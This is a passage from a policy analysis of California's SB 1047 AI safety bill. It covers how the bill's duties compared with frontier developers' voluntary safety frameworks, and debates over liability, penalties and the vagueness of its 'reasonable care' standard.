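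This division largely agrees with the table. The plan and its publication are in Anthropic's core, and the two duties marked as new are among those it wanted to narrow or remove. But Anthropic's core was narrower than that of the bill's supporters. It wanted the law to require a plan and punish lies about it, but to leave the contents to the company. The state would judge the contents only after a catastrophe, when a poor plan would make the company more likely to be liable. Anthropic had promised more than any other developer, and it accepted a duty to do what it had promised, but it did not want the state to decide beforehand whether its promises were good enough.

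The August amendments met some of these objections in full, some in part and some not at all:

| What Anthropic objected to | What the August amendments did |
|---|---|
| Suing developers before any harm | Limited most financial penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, but kept court orders |
| The Frontier Model Division | Abolished it and moved some of its work to an existing state agency |
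| Rules on pricing | Removed them |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | Kept them |
| Broad whistleblower protections | Kept them |
| The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents | Kept it, though Anthropic had asked for 15 days |

Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that some functions of the abolished Frontier Model Division went to the Government Operations Agency. The agency could issue binding rules for auditors but only non-binding guidance to developers on safety. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the ambiguity of this arrangement worried it, and that the audits might not focus on safety if the state handled it badly. Developers would have had to pay for an audit but not to adopt the auditor's recommendations. Anthropic judged the amended bill to be "halfway between our suggested version and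 the original bill."

One amendment brought the bill closer to the companies' promises by adding a duty to publish protocols. Before August, the bill would have had developers send their protocols to the Frontier Model Division. The amended bill dropped the Division and required developers to publish the protocols instead, according to the supporters' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Anthropic had asked for this change, and it matched what the Seoul signers had promised. The bill that OpenAI opposed on 21 August was therefore closer to OpenAI's commitments than the one the Assembly had considered in June.

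### A borderline result

To see how these differences would have worked in practice, suppose that in 2026 a developer has trained a covered model and wants to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer asks students with some training in biology to write plans for a series of laboratory tasks. Half of them use only a search engine, and the other half also use the model. The students with the model do better, but by so little that it might be chance. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds a filter to catch the ones it misses. Expert testers still occasionally get something useful out of it. The developer would like to release the model.

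Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the outcome would have depended on whether the model scored medium or high before safeguards. A model scores medium if it helps only existing experts, and high if it enables people with basic training to create a known threat. The safety team would have sent its evidence to the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI's leadership would have decided. If the model scored medium, the company could have released it. If it scored high, the company would have had to strengthen its security against theft, but could still have released the model if the leadership accepted that safeguards had brought the score down to medium.

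Anthropic's 2023 framework was stricter. Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning before a model was dangerous, so a borderline result could have triggered one. If level 3 security was not yet in place, the company would then have had to pause training and investigate. If it found a false alarm, it would have designed new tests and updated its policy before resuming. If the model really was close to level 3, the company would have delayed further training and release until the level 3 precautions were ready. It could release a level 3 model only if world-class experts spent dozens of hours on each topic and failed to get significant help with a catastrophe. The occasional successes in this example might have been enough to stop the release.

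The Seoul text would have added little to either framework. Under it, the developer would have compared the remaining risk with its own threshold and gone ahead if it judged the risk to be lower. It would have told the public how it was applying its framework, leaving out details that were dangerous to release or commercially sensitive, and would have been expected to share more with trusted parties, such as its home government, where appropriate.

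SB 1047 would not have automatically banned the release. The bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so the comparison with a search engine would have mattered, as it did under both frameworks. The developer would have had to decide whether the model could materially help cause mass casualties, take reasonable care over its safeguards, and withhold the model if the risk remained unreasonable. A developer that honestly thought the difference between the groups was due to chance, and had tested its safeguards well, could probably have released the model.

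The bill would have made more difference after that decision. The developer would have had to keep its test results, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was available and five years longer. Within 30 days of release, its chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a statement to the Attorney General describing the harms the model might cause, the result of the assessment, and the risk that following the protocol would not be enough. An auditor would have examined the developer's compliance within the year. An employee who thought the borderline result had been explained away could have told the Attorney General, who could have asked a court to halt the release without waiting for an attack.

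The bill also required each developer to carry out its protocol "as written." If Anthropic had copied its rule about pausing into its protocol, following that rule would have become a legal duty, while a developer with a looser protocol would have had no such duty. This gave a cautious company some reason to promise less, since each additional promise was one it could break. The bill partly offset this by making the quality of a developer's protocol, compared with those of similar developers, relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If a case reached court, a company that had weakened its protocol would have looked worse.

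### Which companies the premise fits

The second premise is therefore largely true of the safety work, but the companies had promised few of the outside checks. Wiener's claim that the bill asked large labs "to do what they've already committed to doing" fairly described five of the ten duties but overstated the labs' commitments on the rest. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo were more accurate when they wrote that the main difference was accountability, although they left out the customer checks and the lower threshold for damage.

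The premise also fits some companies better than others. It fits Anthropic and OpenAI best, because both had detailed frameworks in operation during the debate. Google DeepMind had published its framework but only aimed to have it working by early 2025, so the bill would have turned Google's tentatively worded plan into a duty.

In August 2024 METR found that only those three of the sixteen Seoul signers had published detailed policies. The other thirteen, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, had only promised to write them. The bill matched what these companies had said they would do, but outsiders could not yet tell whether they were doing it. Meta opposed the bill before publishing the framework that the "we already do this" argument assumed it was following.

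The premise became true of more companies after the veto. By the following March, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had published frameworks and xAI had published a draft, according to METR (2025). But METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, has listed Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI as signers that had not yet published one. If one of these companies had trained a covered model and done business in California, even the duty to write down a safety plan would have required something it had promised but not done. A developer that had signed nothing would have faced nine new duties, or all ten if it also ran a large computing cluster for customers.

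## The liability objection

A developer that skips a safety test faces worse consequences if the law requires the test. Suppose a company that routinely tests its new models for biological risk falls behind schedule and releases one without the test. If the testing was voluntary, the company may have to apologize and answer awkward questions from journalists. If a law required it, the state could also take the company to court.

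The liability objection is the most direct reply to the third premise of the codification argument, that a duty to do what one already does adds little burden. Under such a duty, even a conscientious developer risks liability for an occasional lapse or for tests that a court finds inadequate. In its September request for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce complained of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability."

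The strength of this reply depends on how much liability the bill would have added to existing law. People could already sue developers in 2024, and some of the exposure that opponents attributed to the bill would have existed without it.

### Existing grounds for a lawsuit

Someone harmed by an AI developer's carelessness can sue for negligence, but has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. This would be hard if, for example, a terrorist had used a model to make a weapon that killed people. The developer would argue that it had no duty to prevent a stranger's crime, or that the deaths were caused by the crime rather than by its failure to test the model. American courts had not settled these questions for AI models in 2024.

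If a case got past those obstacles, the jury would have to decide how much testing was reasonable, and it could consider what other developers did. A company could defend itself by showing that it tested as much as its rivals, and would look careless if it had tested less. But industry custom is only evidence of what is reasonable. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs had lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio that could have picked up the storm warnings, and only one company at the time supplied its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device and that courts must decide in the end what care requires.

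In August 2024, only three of the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published detailed safety frameworks. Someone suing over harm from a model could have cited those three to show that serious testing was practical. Under Hand's reasoning, a developer without a framework could not have defended itself by saying that most other signatories lacked one too. So each company that tests its models thoroughly makes it somewhat riskier for the others not to, whether or not a statute requires the tests.

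A company can also be liable for a false safety claim even when nobody has been hurt. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, which include misleading the public about safety. California has a similar law, under which the Attorney General can seek up to $2,500 for each violation. Anthropic therefore exaggerated when it told Newsom in August 2024 that nothing prevented companies from making misleading statements about their safety plans. The harder problem was finding out that a statement was misleading. The commission also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It has to obtain an order, and can then fine the company for breaking it.

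Companies that sell shares to the public take on a further risk. Before its first public sale of shares, an American company generally files an S-1, which describes its business to prospective investors. Investors can sue over a materially misleading statement in an S-1 without proving that the company meant to deceive them, and a serious misdescription of a developer's safety testing could be such a statement. Federal law protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in connection with a company's first public sale of shares.

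Existing law therefore attached some liability even to voluntary practices. But if the company that skipped the test had told no lies and its model had hurt nobody, the state generally had no grounds to act.

### What the bill added

Wiener argued that the bill added very little. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), his letter of 1 July, he called its liability "profoundly smaller and more narrow" than liability under existing law. Anyone injured by any model could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law, whereas the bill let only the Attorney General sue, and only over models that cost more than $100 million to train.

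This was a reasonable description of who could sue, but it did not answer the objection. The bill left existing law in place and described its own duties as "cumulative" with those in other laws, so developers would have faced its liability in addition to their existing liability, even if the bill's was the smaller of the two.

Wiener also left out an indirect effect on private lawsuits. California courts presume that someone who breaks a safety law was negligent if the breach caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. A victim could have tried to use a violation of SB 1047 to establish negligence, even though only the Attorney General could enforce the bill itself. The presumption would have helped most where the bill required a specific action, such as carrying out a safety and security protocol as written. Where the bill required only reasonable care, the victim would have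 had to prove carelessness anyway.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied to Wiener on 2 August, arguing that existing liability was narrower than he had suggested, because most people use software under a contract with the developer, and such contracts tend to block negligence claims for purely financial losses. These contracts protect a developer from claims by a customer whose business loses money when a model fails, but they offer much less protection against claims by the victims SB 1047 was concerned with. Someone injured in an attack on a power grid has probably signed no contract with the model's developer, and has suffered more than a financial loss.

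However, the bill weakened contracts as a defense. The California Legislature's final text voided any contract term meant to free a developer from liability for violating the bill, or to shift that liability to customers in exchange for access. It also directed courts to disregard corporate structures that companies set up purposely and unreasonably to avoid liability.

Andreessen Horowitz had a stronger argument when it called the bill's penalties and shutdown orders "extraordinary remedies." An ordinary negligence suit compensates victims, but it does not let the state collect a percentage of a model's training cost or have the model deleted. These powers were new, and the risk they posed to developers depended on when the state could use them.

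The two sides disagreed less about perjury than they appeared to. Y Combinator had warned that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener replied that perjury requires an intentional lie, and that a good-faith mistake or a wrong prediction would not count. Andreessen Horowitz mostly agreed, though it thought "willfulness" described the standard more accurately. It worried that executives would have to swear to imprecise matters, such as the size of the harms a model might cause. It expected their lawyers to tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the list less informative.

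This prediction is plausible. California's perjury law treats an unqualified statement that the speaker doesn't know to be true much like a known falsehood, so an executive would have had good reason to hedge. But an executive who gave an honest estimate and labeled it as one would have had little to fear. Although the legislature dropped the perjury provision later in August, executives would still have had to sign the estimate, so they would have kept some incentive to pad it.

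### Whether a lawsuit required a catastrophe

Supporters and critics also gave incompatible accounts of when the state could sue. On 1 July Wiener wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and "if a catastrophe then occurs." On 23 July Anthropic wrote that the state could sue for large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred."

The bill changed between the two letters, so each letter has to be compared with the version in print at the time. According to the dates in LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), Wiener was writing about the 20 June version and Anthropic about the 3 July version.

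An earlier version, which the California Legislature printed on 8 April, already had the main features in dispute. A court could issue an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it) only in response to "harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety," but it could impose a financial penalty without either. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described much the same arrangement in its analysis of the amendments that became the 20 June version. Court orders and damages required harm or an imminent risk, but the committee listed the penalties separately and without that condition.

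Wiener's account was therefore wrong about the penalties. It also described the grounds for court orders too narrowly, since a smaller harm or an imminent threat would have been enough. Anthropic's account was right. The law firm Orrick (2024), summarizing the July version, likewise listed penalties among the state's general powers and said that orders to modify, shut down or delete a model were reserved for "special cases."

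The August amendments almost reversed this arrangement:

| Version | Main penalty without harm or an imminent threat | Court order without harm or an imminent threat | Statement under penalty of perjury |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Yes | Possibly, for a full shutdown | Yes |
| June | Yes | No | Yes |
| July | Yes | Modification, shutdown or deletion in "special cases" | Yes |
| August (passed) | No | Yes | No |

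Consumer Watchdog reported in August, in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*, that the Attorney General could now seek an injunction only after a catastrophic event. The final text contains no such limit. Anthropic correctly told Newsom that the Attorney General could enforce the entire bill by injunction before any harm had occurred. It called this power "a vector for overreach," though a much narrower one than the bill had previously contained.

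Even the new condition on penalties required far less than a catastrophe. A violation had to cause death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or pose an imminent threat to public safety. If poor security had allowed a thief to copy a model's weights, the developer might have owed a penalty even if nobody used the stolen copy. Some smaller penalties required no harm. For instance, a cloud company that failed to check its customers could have owed up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

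Critics did not always account for these changes in their letters. When the California Chamber of Commerce wrote to Newsom in September, it cited the removal of perjury as an example of amendments "at the edges of the bill." It did not mention that the largest penalties now depended on harm or an imminent threat, a concession that mattered far more to a developer that might make a harmless mistake.

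### What the penalties would have cost

A court could have imposed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for each later one. For a model with $200 million of training compute, those limits would have been $20 million and $60 million, so three violations could have led to penalties of up to $140 million. The enforcement section had no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a company that skipped the same test on two versions of a model would have committed one or two.

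The April version applied the percentages to the full cost of developing the model, excluding labor. If that cost were $300 million for the same model, the maximums would have been $30 million and $90 million. By August, the percentages applied only to the cost of computing power, at average market prices.

Under the April version, the company could have owed up to $30 million for skipping the test, even if the model had proved harmless. Under the version that passed, it would have owed nothing if the model had hurt nobody and posed no imminent threat, though the Attorney General could have asked a court to make it run the test. It would have faced the $20 million penalty only if skipping the test had caused harm or created such a threat.

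A first penalty of $20 million would have been small compared with the disasters the bill was meant to prevent. It would have been 4 percent of the $500 million in damage at which a cyberattack on critical infrastructure counted as a critical harm. Developers faced a greater risk from damages, which the Attorney General could have sought under the bill, including punitive damages in serious cases, and which victims could have sought under existing law. So after August, the bill's penalties were probably a modest part of what a developer stood to lose from a catastrophe.

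### Engines and laptops

The business coalition's main worry was liability for what other people did with a model. The California Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom to imagine a law under which the designers of a powerful engine had to guarantee that nobody could build a dangerous car with it. The designers would be "automatically liable" for any harm the car did, even if the engine had no defect and they had not helped build the car.

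The engine analogy fits ordinary law but misdescribes the bill. California courts generally do not hold the maker of a sound component liable for a dangerous product that someone else builds with it. The bill's final text required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, and liability was not automatic because the state had to prove a violation. The text also excluded harm from a combination of a model and other software if the model had not materially contributed to the danger.

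The coalition also gave a more realistic example, in which someone fine-tunes a published model, meaning trains it further, on data about chemical or biological weapons that the original developer had deliberately left out. If that person spent more than $10 million and used enough computing power, the bill would have treated them as the developer of a new model. Most such projects would cost far less, and the original developer would then have remained responsible for taking reasonable care against them. The bill also required the original developer's protocol to describe how its tests dealt with such modifications. The coalition was therefore right that the bill made developers think about what strangers might do with their models.

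Whether this was unfair depends on how much a developer can do to prevent misuse. Anthropic wrote in its July letter that if a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, courts would "rightly" not blame the manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent such misuse. A developer, by contrast, can train an AI model to refuse. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

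This is a good answer for a model that the developer runs on its own servers, where it can also watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. It is less convincing for a model whose weights the developer has published, because other people can train the refusals out of it and the developer cannot recall the copies. Such a model is more like the engine. But before publication, the developer can investigate how easily someone could remove the safeguards and how dangerous the model would be without them. An engine maker with a cheap test for whether its engines were likely to end up in bombs would probably be expected to run it.

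The coalition and Andreessen Horowitz also pointed out that the law already punishes people who build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. But those laws target the attacker, who could rarely pay for the damage. They would do little about a developer that had carelessly made the attack easier.

### Suing before the harm or after it

The coalition did not want developers to pay for catastrophes that other people had caused. Anthropic was willing to accept this liability, but opposed enforcement before any harm had occurred. It proposed that a developer should share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practice "in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe."

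Anthropic preferred deterrence. The state would let developers decide how to prevent catastrophes, and the prospect of paying for one would give them a reason to decide well. This approach would use what developers knew about their own technology and would not require a new agency to write standards. Anthropic thought it should appeal even to people who doubted that catastrophic risks were real, since they could ignore the risks "at their own peril." The obvious difficulty is that a catastrophe would harm other people too.

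In an invented example, a safety test costs $3 million, and skipping it raises the chance of a $500 million disaster by one percentage point. If the developer would have to pay for all the damage, skipping the test would cost it $5 million on average, so it would run the test. But if a court would make it pay only a fifth, because a criminal was mostly to blame, the average cost falls to $1 million. The bill's $20 million penalty for a harmful violation adds only $200,000, because it too would apply in just one case in a hundred. The total of $1.2 million is less than the cost of the test, so a developer that cared only about money would skip it.

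Now suppose that the state can fine the developer $20 million for skipping the test whether or not anything goes wrong, as under the July version, and that it catches half of such lapses. Skipping the test then costs $10 million on average, so the developer runs it. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the state will wrongly judge a proper test inadequate and impose the full fine, a developer that tests properly still expects to lose $2 million.

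Anthropic and the bill's original supporters disagreed largely about how large that chance of error was. Anthropic thought it was substantial in such a young field. In its August letter to Newsom, Anthropic added that detailed rules might make more sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two or three years. Two years have now passed since the letter. Separately, opponents objected that the bill was vague, because it was unclear how far a court could judge a developer's tests by what is "reasonable."

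Liability deters less effectively as the potential disaster grows, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and is insured for. If a model enabled $100 billion of damage and its developer was worth $20 billion, the developer would bear at most a fifth of the loss. It would therefore have too little reason to prevent the worst cases, which were the ones the bill was written for. A small company trying to catch up with its rivals might worry even less, because it would have little to lose. In August Anthropic suggested regulating insurance as one way to strengthen incentives. This could help, because an insurer would want to inspect a developer before agreeing to cover it.

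In July, Anthropic proposed that the state should still be able to sue a developer before any harm occurred if the developer failed to adopt, publish or carry out a protocol, made materially false statements about one, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. Under this proposal, the state could have immediately sued the company that skipped its biological test if the company's own protocol had required the test.

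A developer could accept a duty to keep its promises, object to the state judging them in advance, and still test its models carefully. Anthropic's opposition to the July version was therefore poor evidence that its promises were insincere. The coalition's objection is harder to assess this way, because the coalition asked in its letter for a veto of the whole bill and offered no alternative rule for catastrophes made possible by a developer's carelessness.

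### The protocol as evidence

A developer might also have worried that its safety and security protocol would help the other side in court. Suppose its protocol promises thirty hours of expert red-teaming on each dangerous topic, but its staff stop after six. If a disaster follows, the victims' lawyers could quote the protocol instead of having to find an expert to testify that six hours was too few.

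Lawyers could already do something similar with a voluntary framework. Courts often admit a company's own safety rules as evidence of the care required, although breaking such a rule does not by itself prove negligence. The California Legislature's final text took the same approach, treating the quality of a protocol and the developer's record of following it as "relevant but not conclusive."

SB 1047's main addition was that it would have made developers create evidence that could be used against them. Without the bill, a company could avoid leaving a damaging record by writing no framework or keeping few notes of its tests. The bill would have required both a protocol and detailed test records. Andreessen Horowitz had complained that competitors could obtain confidential material through public records requests, and the final text exempted protocols and audit reports from such requests.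 But these documents might still have been used in a lawsuit, because a judge can order a company to hand over documents.

The same records would usually have helped companies that did what they claimed, and the risk fell mainly on those that did less. A developer that could show it had followed a stronger protocol than its rivals' would have had a much better defense than one relying on its executives' memories. Anthropic welcomed this use of protocols, describing them as public documents that record what companies believe "constitutes a reasonable standard of care."

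### Promising less

Developers might also have protected themselves by promising less. The company with the thirty-hour rule could have replaced it with a promise of "appropriate" red-teaming. That would have made it harder to accuse the company of breaking its word, but its rivals and the public would have learned less about what good testing involves.

Voluntary promises also tempt companies to be vague. If a company claims to run a particular test on every model, a regulator or an investor could prove the claim false, which is nearly impossible with a general statement that the company takes safety seriously. Laws against deception and securities law therefore already encourage vague language, and neither requires a company to publish a safety plan.

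SB 1047 would have limited this retreat. A protocol had to state its requirements objectively, and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. A promise of "appropriate" red-teaming would probably have failed that test. The protocol also had to describe protections that would meet the developer's duty of reasonable care if they worked. A developer could still have published a minimal protocol and run extra tests without mentioning them. The models might have been just as safe, but outsiders could not have held the company to the extra tests.

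Anthropic saw a similar danger in requiring transparency alone. Companies might publish very weak plans and face only the "very soft incentive of public disapproval," so Anthropic wanted liability to depend on a plan's quality. Comparing similar developers' protocols, as the bill proposed, would have exposed a company that weakened its promises alone. If the whole industry had weakened its promises together, the comparison would not have revealed it, but a court could still have considered each protocol's quality in its own right. *The T.J. Hooper* would have been a precedent for finding that the whole industry had done too little.

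## The vague standards objection

A developer that might owe damages for careless testing will want to know how much testing is enough. Opponents of SB 1047 often complained that the bill did not specify this. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) wrote in March on behalf of a business coalition that the bill held developers to "incredibly vague, broad, impractical, if not impossible, standards."

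The charge of vagueness covered several complaints. If a city ordered restaurants to keep fish "adequately cold," an owner might complain that the rule doesn't define "adequately," that nobody has worked out how cold fish needs to be, or that the inspector could pass her refrigerator one week and fail it the next. A better definition would resolve only the first complaint.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

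Some undefined terms were easy to fix. In March, for example, the coalition objected that the bill covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, without making clear which models those were. In June the legislature deleted that clause and added the $100 million cost threshold. In August Andreessen Horowitz complained that the definition of artificial intelligence contained undefined terms, such as "outputs" and "environments," and might cover ordinary tools. This mattered little, because a developer's duties applied only to models above the thresholds for computing power and cost, which no ordinary tool came close to meeting.

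Much more depended on how sure a developer had to be that its model was safe. The March version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analyzed, exempted a developer from many duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. On 5 June the California Legislature changed this to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had no such capability and would not come close to having one. The legislature defined the new phrase only by stating that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty." Later that month it dropped the exemption but kept the phrase as a test of whether a developer's safety and security protocol was good enough.

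Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that support openly published AI models, called this definition "open-ended" and asked the legislature to write a fuller one with developers' help. Andreessen Horowitz made the same complaint. They had a point, because the definition explicitly did not require certainty but set no minimum level of confidence. Developers that were 70 percent and 99 percent confident in their models could both have claimed to meet it. Financial auditors use the same phrase for a high but not absolute level of confidence, which suggests a threshold closer to 99 percent. But auditors also have detailed rules about what to check, which AI developers lacked.

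Other critics objected to requirements stricter than those in the bill. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) described a common claim that developers would have to prove or guarantee that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Researchers at Caltech called such a standard "virtually impossible" to meet, but by then the bill already said that it did not require certainty.

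In August the legislature replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care," which shifted the standard from the result to the developer's conduct. Suppose a developer runs every known test for biological risk and gets good results, but nobody knows how well those tests predict what a terrorist could do with the model. The developer may be unable to give reasonable assurance that the model is safe, yet it may well have taken reasonable care. The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* gave a similar reason for the change, saying that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm. Brookings concluded that the new wording probably demanded less rigor but gave developers more legal certainty, because courts have applied it for hundreds of years.

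The final California bill judged developers on more than their conduct. It still banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, with no exception for a developer that had been careful but mistaken, and it did not define "unreasonable."

### Tests that did not exist

Meta's main complaint was that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist." Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote this to Wiener in June 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta added that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the kind of safety testing the bill called for, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use.

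Taken literally, this was an exaggeration. In December 2023, Meta's own researchers had released a benchmark called CyberSecEval, which included tests of how readily a model would help with a cyberattack. But a developer could not determine from such a score alone whether its model might enable $500 million of damage. It would also need evidence that the score predicted real attacks, and an agreed limit above which the score was too high, and no such limit had been agreed in 2024.

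Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose complaint about missing standards Wiener had tried to answer, made a similar argument. In her letter of 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that developers still lacked the standardized evaluations they would need to confirm "with confidence" that a system could cause a critical harm. A week later, she and seven other House Democrats from California told Newsom that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy," as Roll Call (2024) reported.

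Lofgren also objected that the bill made companies "adhere to" guidance that nobody had written. This was a fair description of the 5 June version, which required developers to "implement all covered guidance," including industry best practices. The version Anthropic quoted on 23 July only required them to "consider" such guidance. It is odd to require developers to consider guidance that hasn't been written, but that requirement is hard to violate.

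The August amendments did not end the complaint. On 19 August, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, credited them with adding "flexibility and clarity" but still described AI safety as "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). On 30 August, two technology trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), told Newsom that the bill wrongly assumed that standards existed for measuring the risks of frontier models. The associations were consistent in repeating this objection, since replacing "assurance" with "care" could not create a test for those risks.

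Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the lack of standard measures would cause difficulties for auditors too. An auditor could have checked whether a developer had followed its own protocol, because the bill required the protocol to be specific enough for that. Judging whether the protocol was any good would have been much harder.

Anthropic worried more about the state writing standards too early than about the lack of them. In its July letter, it described safety protocols as "wet clay" and warned that prescriptive rules could end up "locking the industry in" to poor practices. If an agency had made a particular biological test compulsory in 2025, for example, developers might have had to keep using it after researchers found a better one. Anthropic also thought it impractical to set out every test in reproducible detail before a training run that might last months. The legislature partly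 accepted this. Under the final bill, a developer would have had to describe its general testing procedure before training, but would not have had to record the specific tests until before release.

### What had the companies promised, then?

This objection creates a dilemma for companies that had already promised to test their models. If nobody could say what adequate testing was, the public learned very little from a promise to test responsibly. If the promise had a definite meaning, the legislature could have written that meaning into law.

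The dilemma is sharpest for Meta, which promised to measure something that, by its own account, nobody yet knew how to measure. In May 2024 it signed the Seoul commitments, which required it to assess its models against thresholds for intolerable risk. The following month it told Wiener that there were no benchmarks for such testing. Meta had until early 2025 to write its framework and may have hoped that the science would be advanced enough by then.

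A developer can escape the dilemma by pointing out that it can do its best without knowing what a court will consider enough. Suppose it has experts spend thirty hours trying to get dangerous biological advice out of a model, because that is the most useful test it can think of. Its claim to have done so is true and informative to the public, but the developer still cannot know whether a judge would have expected sixty hours or a different test.

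This worry is realistic because courts do not treat a sincere effort as enough. In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man stacked hay near his neighbor's cottages. When people warned him that it might catch fire, he said he would chance it. The hay caught fire, and the cottages burned down. His lawyers argued that he had followed his own best judgment, but the court held him to the caution of a prudent man. American courts apply the same rule, so a developer could do its honest best and still lose.

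The answer therefore defends a developer's sincerity and explains why the developer might oppose a law that lets a court decide what is adequate, but not why it would oppose a law requiring only the thirty hours it says it already spends.

The objection also doesn't cover promises that went beyond doing one's best. The Seoul companies promised not to release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. A company can keep that promise only if its tests can detect when a model has crossed a threshold. If they can't, the company should have promised to run the best tests available and admitted that the tests might miss something.

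### How courts use the word "reasonable"

Supporters replied to complaints about the wording that the law routinely asks people to be "reasonable". Drivers, doctors and builders all have to take reasonable care, and no statute lists everything this involves. California's Civil Code has imposed a general duty of ordinary care since 1872. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that AI developers already owe a similar duty to anyone their work foreseeably endangers. The objection that the phrase was too vague for SB 1047 would therefore apply equally to the law developers were already under.

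When no official standard exists, courts can also consider industry custom and expert testimony. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argued that even a voluntary document, such as the AI risk framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, could carry weight in court. An essay in Noema concluded that a developer that did all the standard testing before a release would probably not be liable if someone misused the model for a huge scam.

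But a familiar legal phrase does not specify how many hours of testing a developer should do. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* noted that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims over software because the standard of care is hard to determine. Van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how courts would define a frontier developer's duty, or which kinds of misuse they would consider foreseeable. They thought states might reach different answers, as states have on gun manufacturers' liability for shootings. Precedents would come slowly, since lawsuits can take years and most end in a settlement.

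This uncertainty would have existed without SB 1047. The bill would have given the Attorney General a new way to bring the question to court, and it would have penalized a developer that guessed wrong and caused harm. But it also listed factors for judging reasonable care, including the quality of the developer's protocol and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. That list would have given the court some guidance, and ordinary negligence law has no such list for AI.

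Andreessen Horowitz went further and suggested that the bill might be unconstitutionally vague, citing the principle that a law must give "fair notice" of what it forbids. Courts apply this principle most strictly to criminal laws, but they allow even those to depend a good deal on judgment. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that federal antitrust law was too vague to support criminal charges. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes observed that a person's fate under the law often depends on correctly estimating some matter of degree. Andreessen Horowitz's argument became weaker when the legislature later removed the threat of prosecution for perjury.

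### Who would decide

Some opponents worried more about who would interpret the standards than about how they were worded. Daniel Jeffries, the chief executive of an AI startup, told Fortune (2024) that nobody wanted "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim." Anthropic similarly worried that the proposed Frontier Model Division might act on its "opinions or political agenda."

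This was a reasonable complaint about the June version, which required developers to implement the Division's guidance and let the Division add its own criteria for safety protocols. Both powers disappeared with the Division in August.

One critic of the "reasonable care" wording asked in SC Media, "Who evaluates this? A government board?" Under the final bill, a court, not the Board of Frontier Models, would have decided whether a developer had taken reasonable care, after the Attorney General sued. Courts can be unpredictable too, but they have to give reasons, and developers can appeal.

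### Waiting for the science

Lofgren wanted California to put the bill aside for further study. Wiener replied that if legislators waited for standards to become completely clear, they would never pass anything. In July 2025, while considering a later Wiener bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared for a sudden leap in what AI can do, or make it impossible to reduce the risk at all.

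Wiener was probably right that standards for frontier AI will never be completely clear, because the models keep changing. Companies also have less reason to agree on a standard if no law will ever refer to it. This supports passing some law, but it doesn't settle how much that law should demand while the science is immature.

A law could require each developer to publish a safety plan and follow it, without fixing what the plan contains. Anthropic proposed roughly this in July 2024, and later laws adopted versions of it. This design answers most of the complaints about vagueness, because the developer chooses the words and the tests, and a court only has to compare what the company did with what it wrote. If researchers find a better test, the company can change its plan without waiting for the legislature. The design is also the purest form of codification, since it requires a company to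 do only what it says it does, and a company that keeps its promises would find it very hard to call such a law vague.

This design permits weak plans. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), made this criticism of the law that California passed the year after the veto. ARI argued that a company could comply while announcing that it did "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it didn't think they were important. It could also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of its plan. Because the law provided no systematic way to check compliance, ARI expected officials to enforce it only in fairly egregious cases.

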